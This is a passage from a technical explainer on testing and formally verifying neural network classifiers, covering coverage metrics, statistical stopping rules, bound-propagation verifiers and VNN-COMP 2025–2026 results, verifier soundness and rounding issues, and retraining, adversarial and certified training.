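Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by updating the score only when a new test raises it, so the score depends on the order of the tests. If activations of 10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the tool ignores the later activations of 5 and −5. If 5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times to measure the effect. For a VGG16 classifier on ImageNet, the lowest score was 10.42 percent below the highest. On CIFAR-10, the largest gap for any of the three models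 was 4.22 percent. Keeping the tests in a fixed order makes the score repeatable, but the order is still arbitrary.

The score also has no upper limit, so a team can't convert it into a percentage of targets covered, and no value means testing is complete. Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer contributed more than 89 percent of the total in every case, so a team can learn little from the score about the other layers.

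Yuan and colleagues had already responded to the point about stopping by arguing that coverage of a neural network is not directly comparable to coverage of ordinary software, and that developers should try to make the score as high as possible. Kim and colleagues accept that this can help a test generator choose its next input or help researchers compare test sets. However, it still gives developers no basis for deciding when to stop testing.

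### The case for coverage

Kim and colleagues still recommend measuring coverage, but with criteria that have separate targets, such as units or sections of their activation ranges. Adding tests can never lower a coverage score of this kind, the order of the tests doesn't affect it, and developers can see which targets are missing. Kim and colleagues concede that full coverage is impractical, but note that the same is true of ordinary software, where developers set aside impossible or unimportant targets and aim for a reasonable level.

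Kim and colleagues also dispute the idea that coverage should rise with the share of failing inputs. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a fault usually covers less code than a large suite in which every test passes. Similarly, a test set made up entirely of adversarial images could miss faults that affect everyday ones. They argue that a good suite needs both kinds of image, so the negative correlations found by Chen and colleagues do not show that coverage is useless. They would rather judge coverage criteria by their sensitivity to real or deliberately introduced faults.

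The experiments by Usman and colleagues offer some support for this defence. Eleven of the 14 criteria and settings they tried gave the highest coverage to the set containing all ten digits. Accuracy stayed between 95.9 and 97.5 percent on all the sets, so a tester could not have used it to spot those containing only one or two digits. Usman and colleagues also argue that structural criteria are more likely to become part of certification procedures because they resemble established measures for ordinary software.

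These arguments justify using coverage to find gaps in a test set, but not stopping when coverage reaches a certain percentage, because none of these studies establishes a level above which few faults remain.

### Statistical stopping rules

A team can also decide when to stop by using random tests to put an upper limit on the model's failure rate. If the model has a failure rate of p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the team can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.0003.

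An image classifier will rarely get 10,000 answers right in a row, so the rule is more useful for a particular serious error, such as missing a pedestrian. Only tests in which that error could occur count towards n. If 400 of the team's images show a pedestrian and the model misses none of them, the bound on the miss rate for such images is 3/400, or 0.75 percent.

The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed, gives the chance that the next test will show behaviour not yet seen:

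chance of new behaviour ≈ f₁ / n

A team can estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new behaviour by dividing the number of behaviours that have occurred exactly once by the number of tests. Suppose the team defines a behaviour as a pair consisting of the correct class and the predicted class. If 40 pairs occur exactly once in 10,000 images, the chance that the next image will produce a new pair is about 0.4 percent. The team could stop testing when this figure falls below a level it chose in advance.

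The estimate depends heavily on how the team defines a behaviour. If the team counted each complete pattern of active units as a behaviour, almost every image might produce its own pattern. Then f₁ would be close to n, and the estimate would stay near 100 percent however long the team tested. A low estimate doesn't mean the model is reliable, since the behaviours already seen may include many errors.

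### Why adaptive search breaks these rules

Both rules assume that the tests are independent random draws from one fixed source. The results apply to real use only if that source also matches the images the model will receive. Fuzzing violates these assumptions because each new input depends on earlier results.

The 3/n rule can mislead when applied to fuzzing results. If a fuzzer makes a million changes to 100 photographs and finds no failure, the rule puts the failure rate below three in a million, even though the images show only 100 scenes and may not resemble anything the model will process in use. When a fuzzer does find failures, the proportion of tests that fail is just as misleading, because the fuzzer is designed to search for failures.

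Good-Turing estimates can be too low when a fuzzer returns to inputs that produced new behaviour, as many fuzzers do. Suppose 40 behaviours have each occurred exactly once in 10,000 tests, and the fuzzer then makes one near-copy of the input behind 30 of them. If each copy repeats the same behaviour, only 10 behaviours have still occurred exactly once after 10,030 tests. The estimated chance that the next test will show a new behaviour falls from 0.4 to about 0.1 percent, although the team has learned nothing about behaviours it has not seen. The team might therefore stop testing too early.

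The team can avoid this by setting aside a random sample of images from actual use, keeping it out of both fuzzing and training, and applying the statistical rules only to that sample. The fuzzer can then run until its time limit. If it produces a valid image that makes the model fail, the team still has an error to fix, but should not count it towards the estimated failure rate.

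## Proving properties of a trained network

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, there are 3^3072 possible images, or about 10^1,465. No fuzzer can test them all, but a verifier can prove that a network gives the same answer on every one, because it calculates with the whole set at once.

### Bound propagation

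In bound propagation, the verifier starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input. It uses these to calculate limits for the units in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, assumes the worst combination of inputs at every step.

A ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 has a weighted sum between 0.7 and 1.3 when its first input lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its second between 0.4 and 0.6. Because this range is positive, the unit is on throughout the region, and the verifier can replace it with a linear formula. If the limits on the sum were −0.2 and 0.4 instead, the unit would be undecided, because the limits allow it to be either on or off.

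For a picture of a bus, the verifier computes a lower bound, across the region being checked, on the score for "bus" minus the score for each other class. If all these bounds are above zero, the network answers "bus" for every input in the region. If the bounds are loose, the verifier may fail to prove this even when it is true, but any proof it finds is correct as long as the true differences never fall below the bounds.

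A network with one input and two ReLU units shows how limits become loose:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives y an upper bound of 2 and cannot settle whether y is always at most 1.5. The property holds, because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. The bound is too loose because interval arithmetic bounds the two units separately.

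Splitting the range once, at x = 0, is enough to prove that y is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1. When x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is off and y = x, which is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is off and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Many current verifiers use straight lines as limits, which keep track of how each unit depends on the input. If the weighted sum z of an undecided unit lies between l (below zero) and u (above zero), then

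αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and (−x + 1)/2 for the second. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and the result is 1. The linear limits therefore prove the property without a split.

The choice of α also affects how tight the bound is. On the same range, y = x − ReLU(x) is never above 0. The lower line gives y ≤ (1 − α)x, which proves only that y is at most 1 when α = 0, but proves that y is at most 0 when α = 1. Large networks have many such slopes to choose, and a verifier can use gradients to find good ones.

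### Branching on undecided units

In a deep network, even linear limits become loose as the errors build up from layer to layer. A verifier then combines them with branching, in a method called branch and bound:

1. It searches for a counterexample, often with gradients. If it finds one, the property is false and the work is over.
2. It computes limits for the whole region. If they satisfy the property, the proof is complete.
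3. Otherwise, it picks an undecided unit and divides the problem into a case where the unit is on and a case where it is off.
4. It computes new limits for each case, sets aside the cases that satisfy the property and splits the rest again.

A verifier can also split the range of an input, as in the example above. This works well for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance network, which has only five inputs. Image networks have thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually split on their units instead.

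In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks. It extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear programs, and put off splitting a unit into its active and inactive cases until necessary. The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

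VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2020, now allows 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all of them in July 2026. One, α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), needed about two seconds for many of the proofs. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement.

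α,β-CROWN also won the competition in both years. Its name comes from two refinements of linear bounds. The α part chooses the slopes with gradients, and the β part includes the conditions from each split when it computes new limits. The tool handles many cases at once on a GPU.

### Why branches can multiply

If the verifier can't prove the property early for any case, each split doubles the number of cases, so n undecided units can require 2^n branches. One split often decides other units too, but some problems have no known shortcut.

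Logic puzzles are a source of such problems. Suppose each input stands for "true" (1) or "false" (0) but may take any value in between. The network can compute

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

which equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x above it. The result is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. A requirement that it be zero for every input therefore forces each input to be true or false, and other units can check whether these values satisfy a logical formula. To prove that the network never reports success, the verifier has to prove that no combination of n true-or-false values satisfies the formula.

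Suppose an input x between 0 and 1 must satisfy x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which is true only when x is 0 or 1. Linear bounds alone don't rule out any other value, because they allow ReLU(2x − 1) to be as large as x. The verifier has to split the range at x = 0.5 before the bounds force x to 0 in one case and 1 in the other. With n such inputs, it must in the worst case split the range of every input and check all 2^n combinations.

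Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used the same idea to build a VNN-COMP benchmark from 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100 problems in 2026, even though 100 variables have about 10^30 possible combinations of values.

How a network computes a function also affects how hard the function is to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University wrote a program, Relusplitter, that rewrites a network to have more undecided units without changing its outputs. Ladner and colleagues included 120 problems from this work, some with original networks and some with rewritten ones. The two best tools solved all 120, while a simple baseline without branching solved 43 percent.

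### What incomplete methods give up

A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, while an incomplete one may return "unknown" however long it runs. A verifier that leaves out branching is incomplete but needs much less computation, and it can still be sound.

Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool of this kind, SuperSimple, in the 2026 competition. It searches for a counterexample, tries two versions of linear bounds and then stops. It solved 46 percent of the 3,373 problems in the main track (1,551), compared with 94 percent (3,164) for α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple solved 99.3 percent of the problems on a set of malware classifiers, so a team with such a network might gain little from a more elaborate tool.

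On classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (33) but proved nothing. The lack of proofs is partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which built the benchmark, removed the images that basic linear bounds could handle. SuperSimple would do better on ordinary test images.

Some tools give up soundness instead. SobolBox samples the inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports a property as proven if none of those outputs violates it. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". Another tool, NNV, offers a statistical method for large networks with only probabilistic guarantees.

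### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids branching by proving a property of a different classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning class with a probability of at least p, where p is above 0.5. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

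R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values.

In the running example, the team can run 576 inferences per image. Suppose the network labels all 576 noisy copies of a bus picture "bus". By the 3/n rule, the team can be 95 percent confident that p is at least 0.9948, for which Φ⁻¹ is about 2.56. With σ = 0.25, R is about 0.64. A single pixel value could change by 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. But if all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image changed equally, each could move by only about 0.0017, which is less than half a brightness level.

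The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size or design. But a certificate can be wrong. At 95 percent confidence, this could affect up to about 500 of 10,000 images, so a higher confidence level would be wise. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, which the team would have to use after release. With 100 noisy copies, each answer would take half a second instead of 5 milliseconds. The network also has to recognise noisy images, which usually requires training on them.

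### Competition results in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is a useful source on what verifiers can do because the organisers run all the tools themselves, on rented cloud computers of equal cost. The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half the participants, and nine extended ones. The time limits for the problems in a benchmark could total at most six hours. Eight teams submitted tools, one withdrew, and Kaulen and colleagues ranked the other seven. Four of these list a licence for Gurobi (an optimisation program) or MATLAB (a commercial programming environment), so a company may have to pay for other software to use them.

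A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that guessed would have to be right more than 93.75 percent of the time to gain points. In 2026 the penalty had a large effect on NeuralSAT, the previous year's runner-up. On a set of sentence classifiers called safeNLP, it earned 9,630 points for 963 right answers but lost 12,900 for 86 wrong ones.

The table gives the size of several networks and the percentage of problems that α,β-CROWN solved, either with a proof or with a counterexample.

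| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100 | 100 |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
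| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 100 | 95.2 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs can vary. The 2026 competition also included VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. However, some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, and the time limits averaged 20 minutes per property. By contrast, no tool proved any of the 45 properties for a set of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly limited to two values. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them and did not resolve the other nine.

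The rise on CIFAR-100 may not all be progress, because the problems can change from year to year. For example, the Collins RUL set had 39 true properties and 23 false ones in 2025, but 45 and 17 in 2026. Developers can also tune their tools for the benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed several of them, including CIFAR-100. A company that runs the same tool on its own network should expect to solve fewer problems, at least until it learns to configure the tool.

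The July 2026 competition was larger, with 13 ranked tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0 in the main track, just ahead of a newcomer, Vibecheck, with 2,278.6. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write Vibecheck in two months. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems in the main track and gave no wrong answers, which suggests that building a strong verifier takes much less labour than it used to.

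### Verifier bugs

A verifier may itself contain bugs, and a false proof is harder to notice than a crash. The competition's organizers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the tool that reports the property as false must produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof earns the same 10 points as a correct one.

The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench to catch such errors. It contains networks with counterexamples that the team made hard to find. In the 2025 version, every property was false, so any claimed proof was probably the result of a bug. The 2026 version had 60 problems and included some true properties. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. PyRAT and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, gave none, but PyRAT left 39 problems undecided and CORA left 46.

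Some wrong answers in the competition are invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. A new tool, Agate, gave 955 wrong answers in 2026, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code for writing out counterexamples. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but the engineer can discover the error by running it through the network, which isn't possible with a false proof.

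A team can check a verifier by running images from the region through the network and comparing every activation with the limits that the verifier computed. If an activation falls outside them by more than a rounding error, the verifier has a bug. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, includes such a check. Passing it doesn't prove that the verifier has no bugs. A stronger safeguard is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a smaller, simpler program can check each step. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition.

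### Exact and rounded arithmetic

Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Suppose a network computes

y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

for x between 0.6 and 1. In exact arithmetic, y equals x, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.5. But 32-bit numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Adding x changes nothing after rounding, and the network in use returns 0. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such extreme values, but someone who supplies a model to another company could add them on purpose.

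Rounding affects the verifier's own calculations too. A verifier can account for this by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so that the true value stays between them. PyRAT's developers claim it is sound for rounded arithmetic, but in 2026 they limited this claim to the CPU version, and they used a GPU in the competition.

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, so they scored all the tools twice. The strict scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on the organisers' computer, while the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The table gives the number of wrong answers in the main track, which indicates how often such differences matter.

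| Tool | Strict check | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

Each tool's number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as its number of wrong answers rose. Excluding SobolBox, which doesn't claim to be sound, 51 answers changed from accepted proofs to wrong answers, about 1.2 percent of the 4,129 proofs that the other four affected tools had under the strict check. That share may be acceptable for a test report, but it is awkward for a method meant to rule out exceptions.

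Some of these cases look like more than harmless rounding. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 properties and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so their results conflicted on at least 19. Under the strict check, NNV lost no points and came first on this benchmark. NNV's statistical method for large networks may explain the conflicting answers.

The organisers changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated region, but its output may miss the condition by up to 0.0001. Such a borderline counterexample earns full points without counting against another tool's proof, so two contradictory answers can both earn points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that how borderline cases are classified may still depend on how a computer runs the network. A team can avoid most of these disputes by requiring a small safety margin, for example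 that the score for "bus" exceed every other score by at least 0.001.

### Proofs about a different network

Before verification, the team exports its model to an ONNX file. If the export changes an operation, or the released software runs it differently, the proof covers a different network from the one people use. Compiling a model can cause the same problem, as with the PyTorch function that returned infinity for ordinary inputs. In 2025, some tools listed outputs for their counterexamples that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, which the organisers used to run the networks.

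The team can include the exported file in its nightly comparison with the released version. This should reveal a wrongly scaled input or a missing layer, but agreement on the test images doesn't guarantee agreement everywhere in the regions the proofs cover.

Researchers also simplify networks to make them easier to verify. For the competition's object-detection benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the main part of YOLOv2, a well-known detector, with a much smaller network. A benchmark on database software replaces a tree of several networks with one larger network. These changes are reasonable for comparing verifiers, but a company that did the same could prove properties only of the substitute network.

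Safety can also depend on the system around the network. A proof about one ACAS Xu advisory doesn't show that two aircraft stay apart, because each advisory changes the inputs that the network receives next. CORA can analyse such feedback loops, but VNN-COMP tests only single passes through a network.

### How far proofs reach on transformers

Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks because the multiplications and exponentials in attention can't be split into two linear cases, on and off, as a ReLU unit can. A verifier has to bound each of these operations separately and split ranges of values into smaller ranges.

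The competition's vision-transformer benchmark used the same two networks in 2025 and 2026. They have two and three layers and about 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. ViT-Base, a common full-sized vision transformer, has about 86 million, more than 1,000 times as many. The α,β-CROWN team also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of a transformer, with a version easier to verify. The two networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs with 59.8 and 62.2 percent accuracy. In the properties to be verified, each pixel value can change by one brightness level, and tools have 100 seconds per property.

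In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but there is good reason to doubt this result. The team that built the benchmark had removed images for which it could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and the team warns that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave 10 wrong answers on two other benchmarks and solved only 24.5 percent of the CIFAR-100 problems. α,β-CROWN's score of about 62 percent is a safer estimate of what a verifier can do on these networks. The team had also removed images that were easy to prove, so the share would probably be higher for ordinary images.

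Proofs about language are still further from the models people use. In safeNLP, a language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier doesn't check this model, only a small classifier that receives 30 of the numbers, has one hidden layer of 128 units and sorts sentences into two classes. To define a region, the researchers reworded a sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 properties and found counterexamples for 662. A point inside a box may not correspond to any real sentence, so a counterexample doesn't necessarily show a mistake that a user could trigger.

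Work on larger models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint on verifying large GPT models, but none of the benchmarks they describe contains a large language model.

### Fitting proofs into the night

With a time limit of 60 seconds per image, the team in the running example could need almost seven days to check its whole test set once:

10,000 × 60 seconds = 600,000 seconds

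The 8-hour window has room for 480 images if every proof runs to the limit. That is less than 5 percent of the set.

Many proofs finish in under 60 seconds, so the team can use its time better by first trying a fast, incomplete method on every image. At one second per image, this takes about 2.8 hours and leaves 18,800 seconds, enough for full 60-second attempts on 313 of the undecided images.

Kaulen measured how many images α,β-CROWN, a strong verifier, leaves undecided. He ran it on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The classifiers' developers had trained them to make proofs easier. The table covers four of the six. "Proven" is the share of images that the network classified correctly and for which the tool proved local robustness. The last column is the time the tool would spend on the unfinished images if it ran them one at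 a time.

| Network and largest pixel change | Accuracy | Proven | Unfinished images | Time on unfinished images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 658 | 7.6 days |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 1,433 | 16.6 days |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 134 | 1.6 days |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 236 | 2.7 days |

For the first network, the true share of correct and robust answers lies between 66.0 and 72.6 percent, because the verifier did not finish checking 658 images, and any of them could be robust or not. The wider network was more accurate, but the verifier left more than twice as many images unfinished. A team that enlarges its model to raise accuracy may therefore be able to prove robustness for fewer images.

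These networks process images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. For a larger classifier, the VGG-16 benchmark is a better comparison. At the benchmark's average limit of 20 minutes per property, the team could attempt 24 proofs a night. It would have to reserve them for the images where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those with a pedestrian close to the car. It would also need new proofs after each retraining unless it could reuse part of the earlier ones.

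## Retraining on the failures found

A night of fuzzing might produce a few hundred valid images that the model gets wrong. The team can fix some causes directly, such as wrong training labels or code that scales the pixels incorrectly. Often, though, nobody can identify the cause, so the team labels the failing images, adds them to the training data and retrains the model.

Retraining a network on the failures found may not fix the fault that caused them. A large network can learn the right answers for a few hundred images without getting better at similar ones. Retraining also changes the weights that produce all its other answers, so some that were right can become wrong.

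### The retraining loop

The team repeatedly generates tests, labels the valid ones, retrains the model and tests it again. Suppose the fuzzer finds 200 failures and the team adds them all to the training data. The retrained model gets 190 of them right, but the fuzzer then finds 200 different failures in it. From these counts alone, the team can't tell whether the model has improved, because a fuzzer with a fixed time limit may find 200 failures in a good model as well as in a bad one.

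Monday's images are also weaker tests now that the model has trained on them, because it may answer correctly only by having memorized them. The team could train on half of the failures and keep the other half for testing, with all versions of a photograph in the same half. Even then, later retraining can bring back an error that earlier retraining removed.

Retraining a model on the failures found does not guarantee that fewer errors will remain. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) built a series of training sets, each containing all the failures from the previous set plus new ones. They retrained the original model on each set and measured its quality in several ways, such as how often altered images fooled it. None of the measures improved steadily as the sets grew.

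Part of the change from one model to the next is random, because training usually starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9 percent difference in accuracy between attempts to reproduce the same training run on different platforms. A team that sees a small improvement after adding failures to the training data should therefore retrain a few times with and without them before attributing the improvement to the new images.

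### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the search for failures inside the training run. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L, the measure of error, small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst allowed change δ to each image:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

Here f is the network, xᵢ is one of N training images and yᵢ is its label. The inner maximum is an attack on the current weights, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to resist it. After each adjustment, the attack starts again.

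The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) carries out the attack in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, then changes each pixel's value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If ε is 0.03, a pixel value of 0.50 becomes 0.53 when brightening that pixel would raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts with a small random change and takes several smaller steps, keeping the total change to each pixel within ε. Neither method is certain to find the worst change, so a model that resists both may still fail under a better attack.

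An attack step needs one pass forward through the network and one pass back, about the same work as an ordinary training update. With K steps per update, training therefore costs about K + 1 times as much. If the nightly model normally trains in 3 hours, FGSM raises this to about 6 hours, and PGD with seven steps raises it to 24:

3 hours × (7 + 1) = 24 hours

A team that retrains every night would have no time left for testing. It could run fewer attack steps or start from the previous night's weights, but either choice may make the model less robust.

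Adversarial training can also make a model worse on ordinary inputs. Yang and colleagues found a statistically significant drop in accuracy on unaltered images after retraining with generated failures, but they did not report the size of the drop.

In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained all the layers of two language models used as text classifiers, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT, on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. The models learned every attacked example in the mixture, but their accuracy on separate ordinary examples fell from 98–99 percent to 80.8–93.8 percent. These figures overstate the loss because the researchers included only examples that a prepared version of the model had classified correctly, so improvements on other examples could not count. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas full adversarial training creates new ones as the weights change.

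### Failures from one method that another does not repair

Yang and colleagues also asked whether training against one kind of test protects a model from another. They repeated a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, which compared DeepHunter, the coverage-driven fuzzer, with PGD. The replication kept the original three datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs) and added a dataset of satellite images, a larger network and FGSM.

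DeepHunter can use transformations that gradient attacks cannot, and Yan and colleagues had suggested that this was why PGD training did not repair the failures DeepHunter found. To check, Yang and colleagues made two restricted versions of DeepHunter. One could change only contrast, brightness, individual pixel values and noise, which they classed as differentiable (usable by a gradient search). The other could only shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur the image.

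The table gives the results of six tests by Yang and colleagues, who treated p-values below 0.05 as significant. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

| Question | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Do failures that raise coverage improve a model more than failures that do not? | No significant difference | 0.079–0.487 |
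| Do gradient attacks cause more errors than DeepHunter? | Yes | below 0.001 |
| Does DeepHunter cause more errors with differentiable changes than with the others? | No significant difference | 0.45 |
| Does retraining lower accuracy on ordinary images? | Yes | 0.002 |
| Does training on gradient attacks lower accuracy on DeepHunter's tests? | Yes | 0.024 |
| Does such training help more against DeepHunter's differentiable changes? | No | not stated |

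Gradient-based training did not repair DeepHunter's failures even when DeepHunter could use only differentiable changes, which counts against the explanation by Yan and colleagues. Retraining on DeepHunter's images also did not repair the failures that gradient attacks had found.

Another possible explanation is that the two methods tested different images, even when both used differentiable changes. On small photographs, Yang and colleagues let the gradient attacks change each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels, and a change in brightness or contrast can move many pixels further than that. The replication also reports statistical significance but not effect sizes, and its networks were small by current standards. It is still good evidence that a team should retest with every method it cares about after retraining with any one of them.

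Protection against one attack sometimes carries over to others. *DeepProv* (2025) describes repairing selected units of a network in response to a particular attack. On a digit classifier, a repair made against FGSM raised accuracy under that attack from 5.3 to 73.1 percent, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 97.7 to 97.1 percent. Such repairs often gave partial protection against other attacks, though less against more complex ones. The comparison did not include a coverage-driven fuzzer such as DeepHunter.

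### Adding counterexamples to the training data

A team can use its failures to choose or create further training images instead of adding only the failures themselves. You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, compared three methods of this kind as part of a larger study:

- HUDD groups failing images by the patterns they produce inside the network, then selects similar images for retraining.
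- FSGMix estimates from a few failures how to alter the training images, and makes two altered copies of each.
- DeepRepair trains a second network to give ordinary training images the visual style of the failures.

The largest network in the study was DenseNet121, which has 249 layers and sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the average time for one fix on a computer with two GPUs. New errors are the percentage of all test images that the model classified correctly before the fix and incorrectly afterwards.

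| Method | Time, CIFAR-10 | New errors, CIFAR-10 | Time, ImageNet | New errors, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUDD | 6 h 46 min | 4.77% | 12 h 6 min | 0.18% |
| FSGMix | 13 min | 0.01% | 25 h 32 min | 3.51% |
| DeepRepair | 4 h 23 min | 0.23% | 35 h 22 min | 1.02% |

None of the methods could fix the ImageNet model within the 8-hour window. HUDD also made the models less robust to attack on all five datasets. You et al. suggest that the networks may have overfitted to the small number of failures.

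The full study covered 16 methods, six of which retrain or adjust the whole model. On average, these six corrected 14.82 percent of the errors on separate test images and introduced new errors on 1.94 percent of all test images. For a model with 86.22 percent accuracy on 10,000 images, these rates would mean correcting about 204 of its 1,378 errors and introducing 194 new ones. Across all 16 methods, only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset corrected more than 5 percent of the errors without reducing overall accuracy.

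Success on a small network did not reliably predict success on a large one. Apricot trains 20 further models on subsets of the training data and uses them to work out how to adjust the original model's weights. It corrected over 70 percent of a digit classifier's errors but only 2.62 percent of those made by ResNet18, an 18-layer photograph classifier, and it reduced DenseNet121's accuracy by more than 10 percent.

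You et al. tried to reduce the side effects of the fix by combining the old and fixed models, for example by averaging their scores. In the five cases they tested, this reduced the side effects while keeping accuracy fairly high. The team in the running example would have to run both models in deployment, which would double the time per image to about 10 milliseconds.

None of these methods guarantees a repair. A team can get a guarantee by checking each new version with a verifier and repeating the repair until the verifier finds a proof, but that may never happen. Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), built two such loops to compare with their own method. They tested the loops on 423 properties that networks from the 2022 verification competition had failed. With 10 minutes per property, the loop based on retraining succeeded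 on 185, and the loop based on an earlier editing method on 117.

### Training for provability

Certified training aims to produce a network that is easy to verify. Adversarial training uses the worst image an attack has found, while certified training uses a bound on the worst image that could exist. In interval bound propagation, the training program carries lower and upper limits through the network, as a simple verifier does, then adjusts the weights to improve the worst score difference that the limits allow.

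Suppose the limits for a picture of a bus allow the "bus" score to be as low as 3 and the "lorry" score to be as high as 4. Training changes the weights to separate these limits, even if no attack has found an image for which "lorry" scores highest. If the lower limit for "bus" rises above the upper limits for all the other classes, this proves that the model classifies every image in that region as a bus.

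Training with simple intervals requires two limits for each unit instead of one value, so each update takes roughly twice as long as usual. A 3-hour run would take about 6 hours. This training does not ensure that the limits separate for every image. Tao and Thakur point out that even leading certified-training methods cannot guarantee this property, so a verifier still has to check the finished network.

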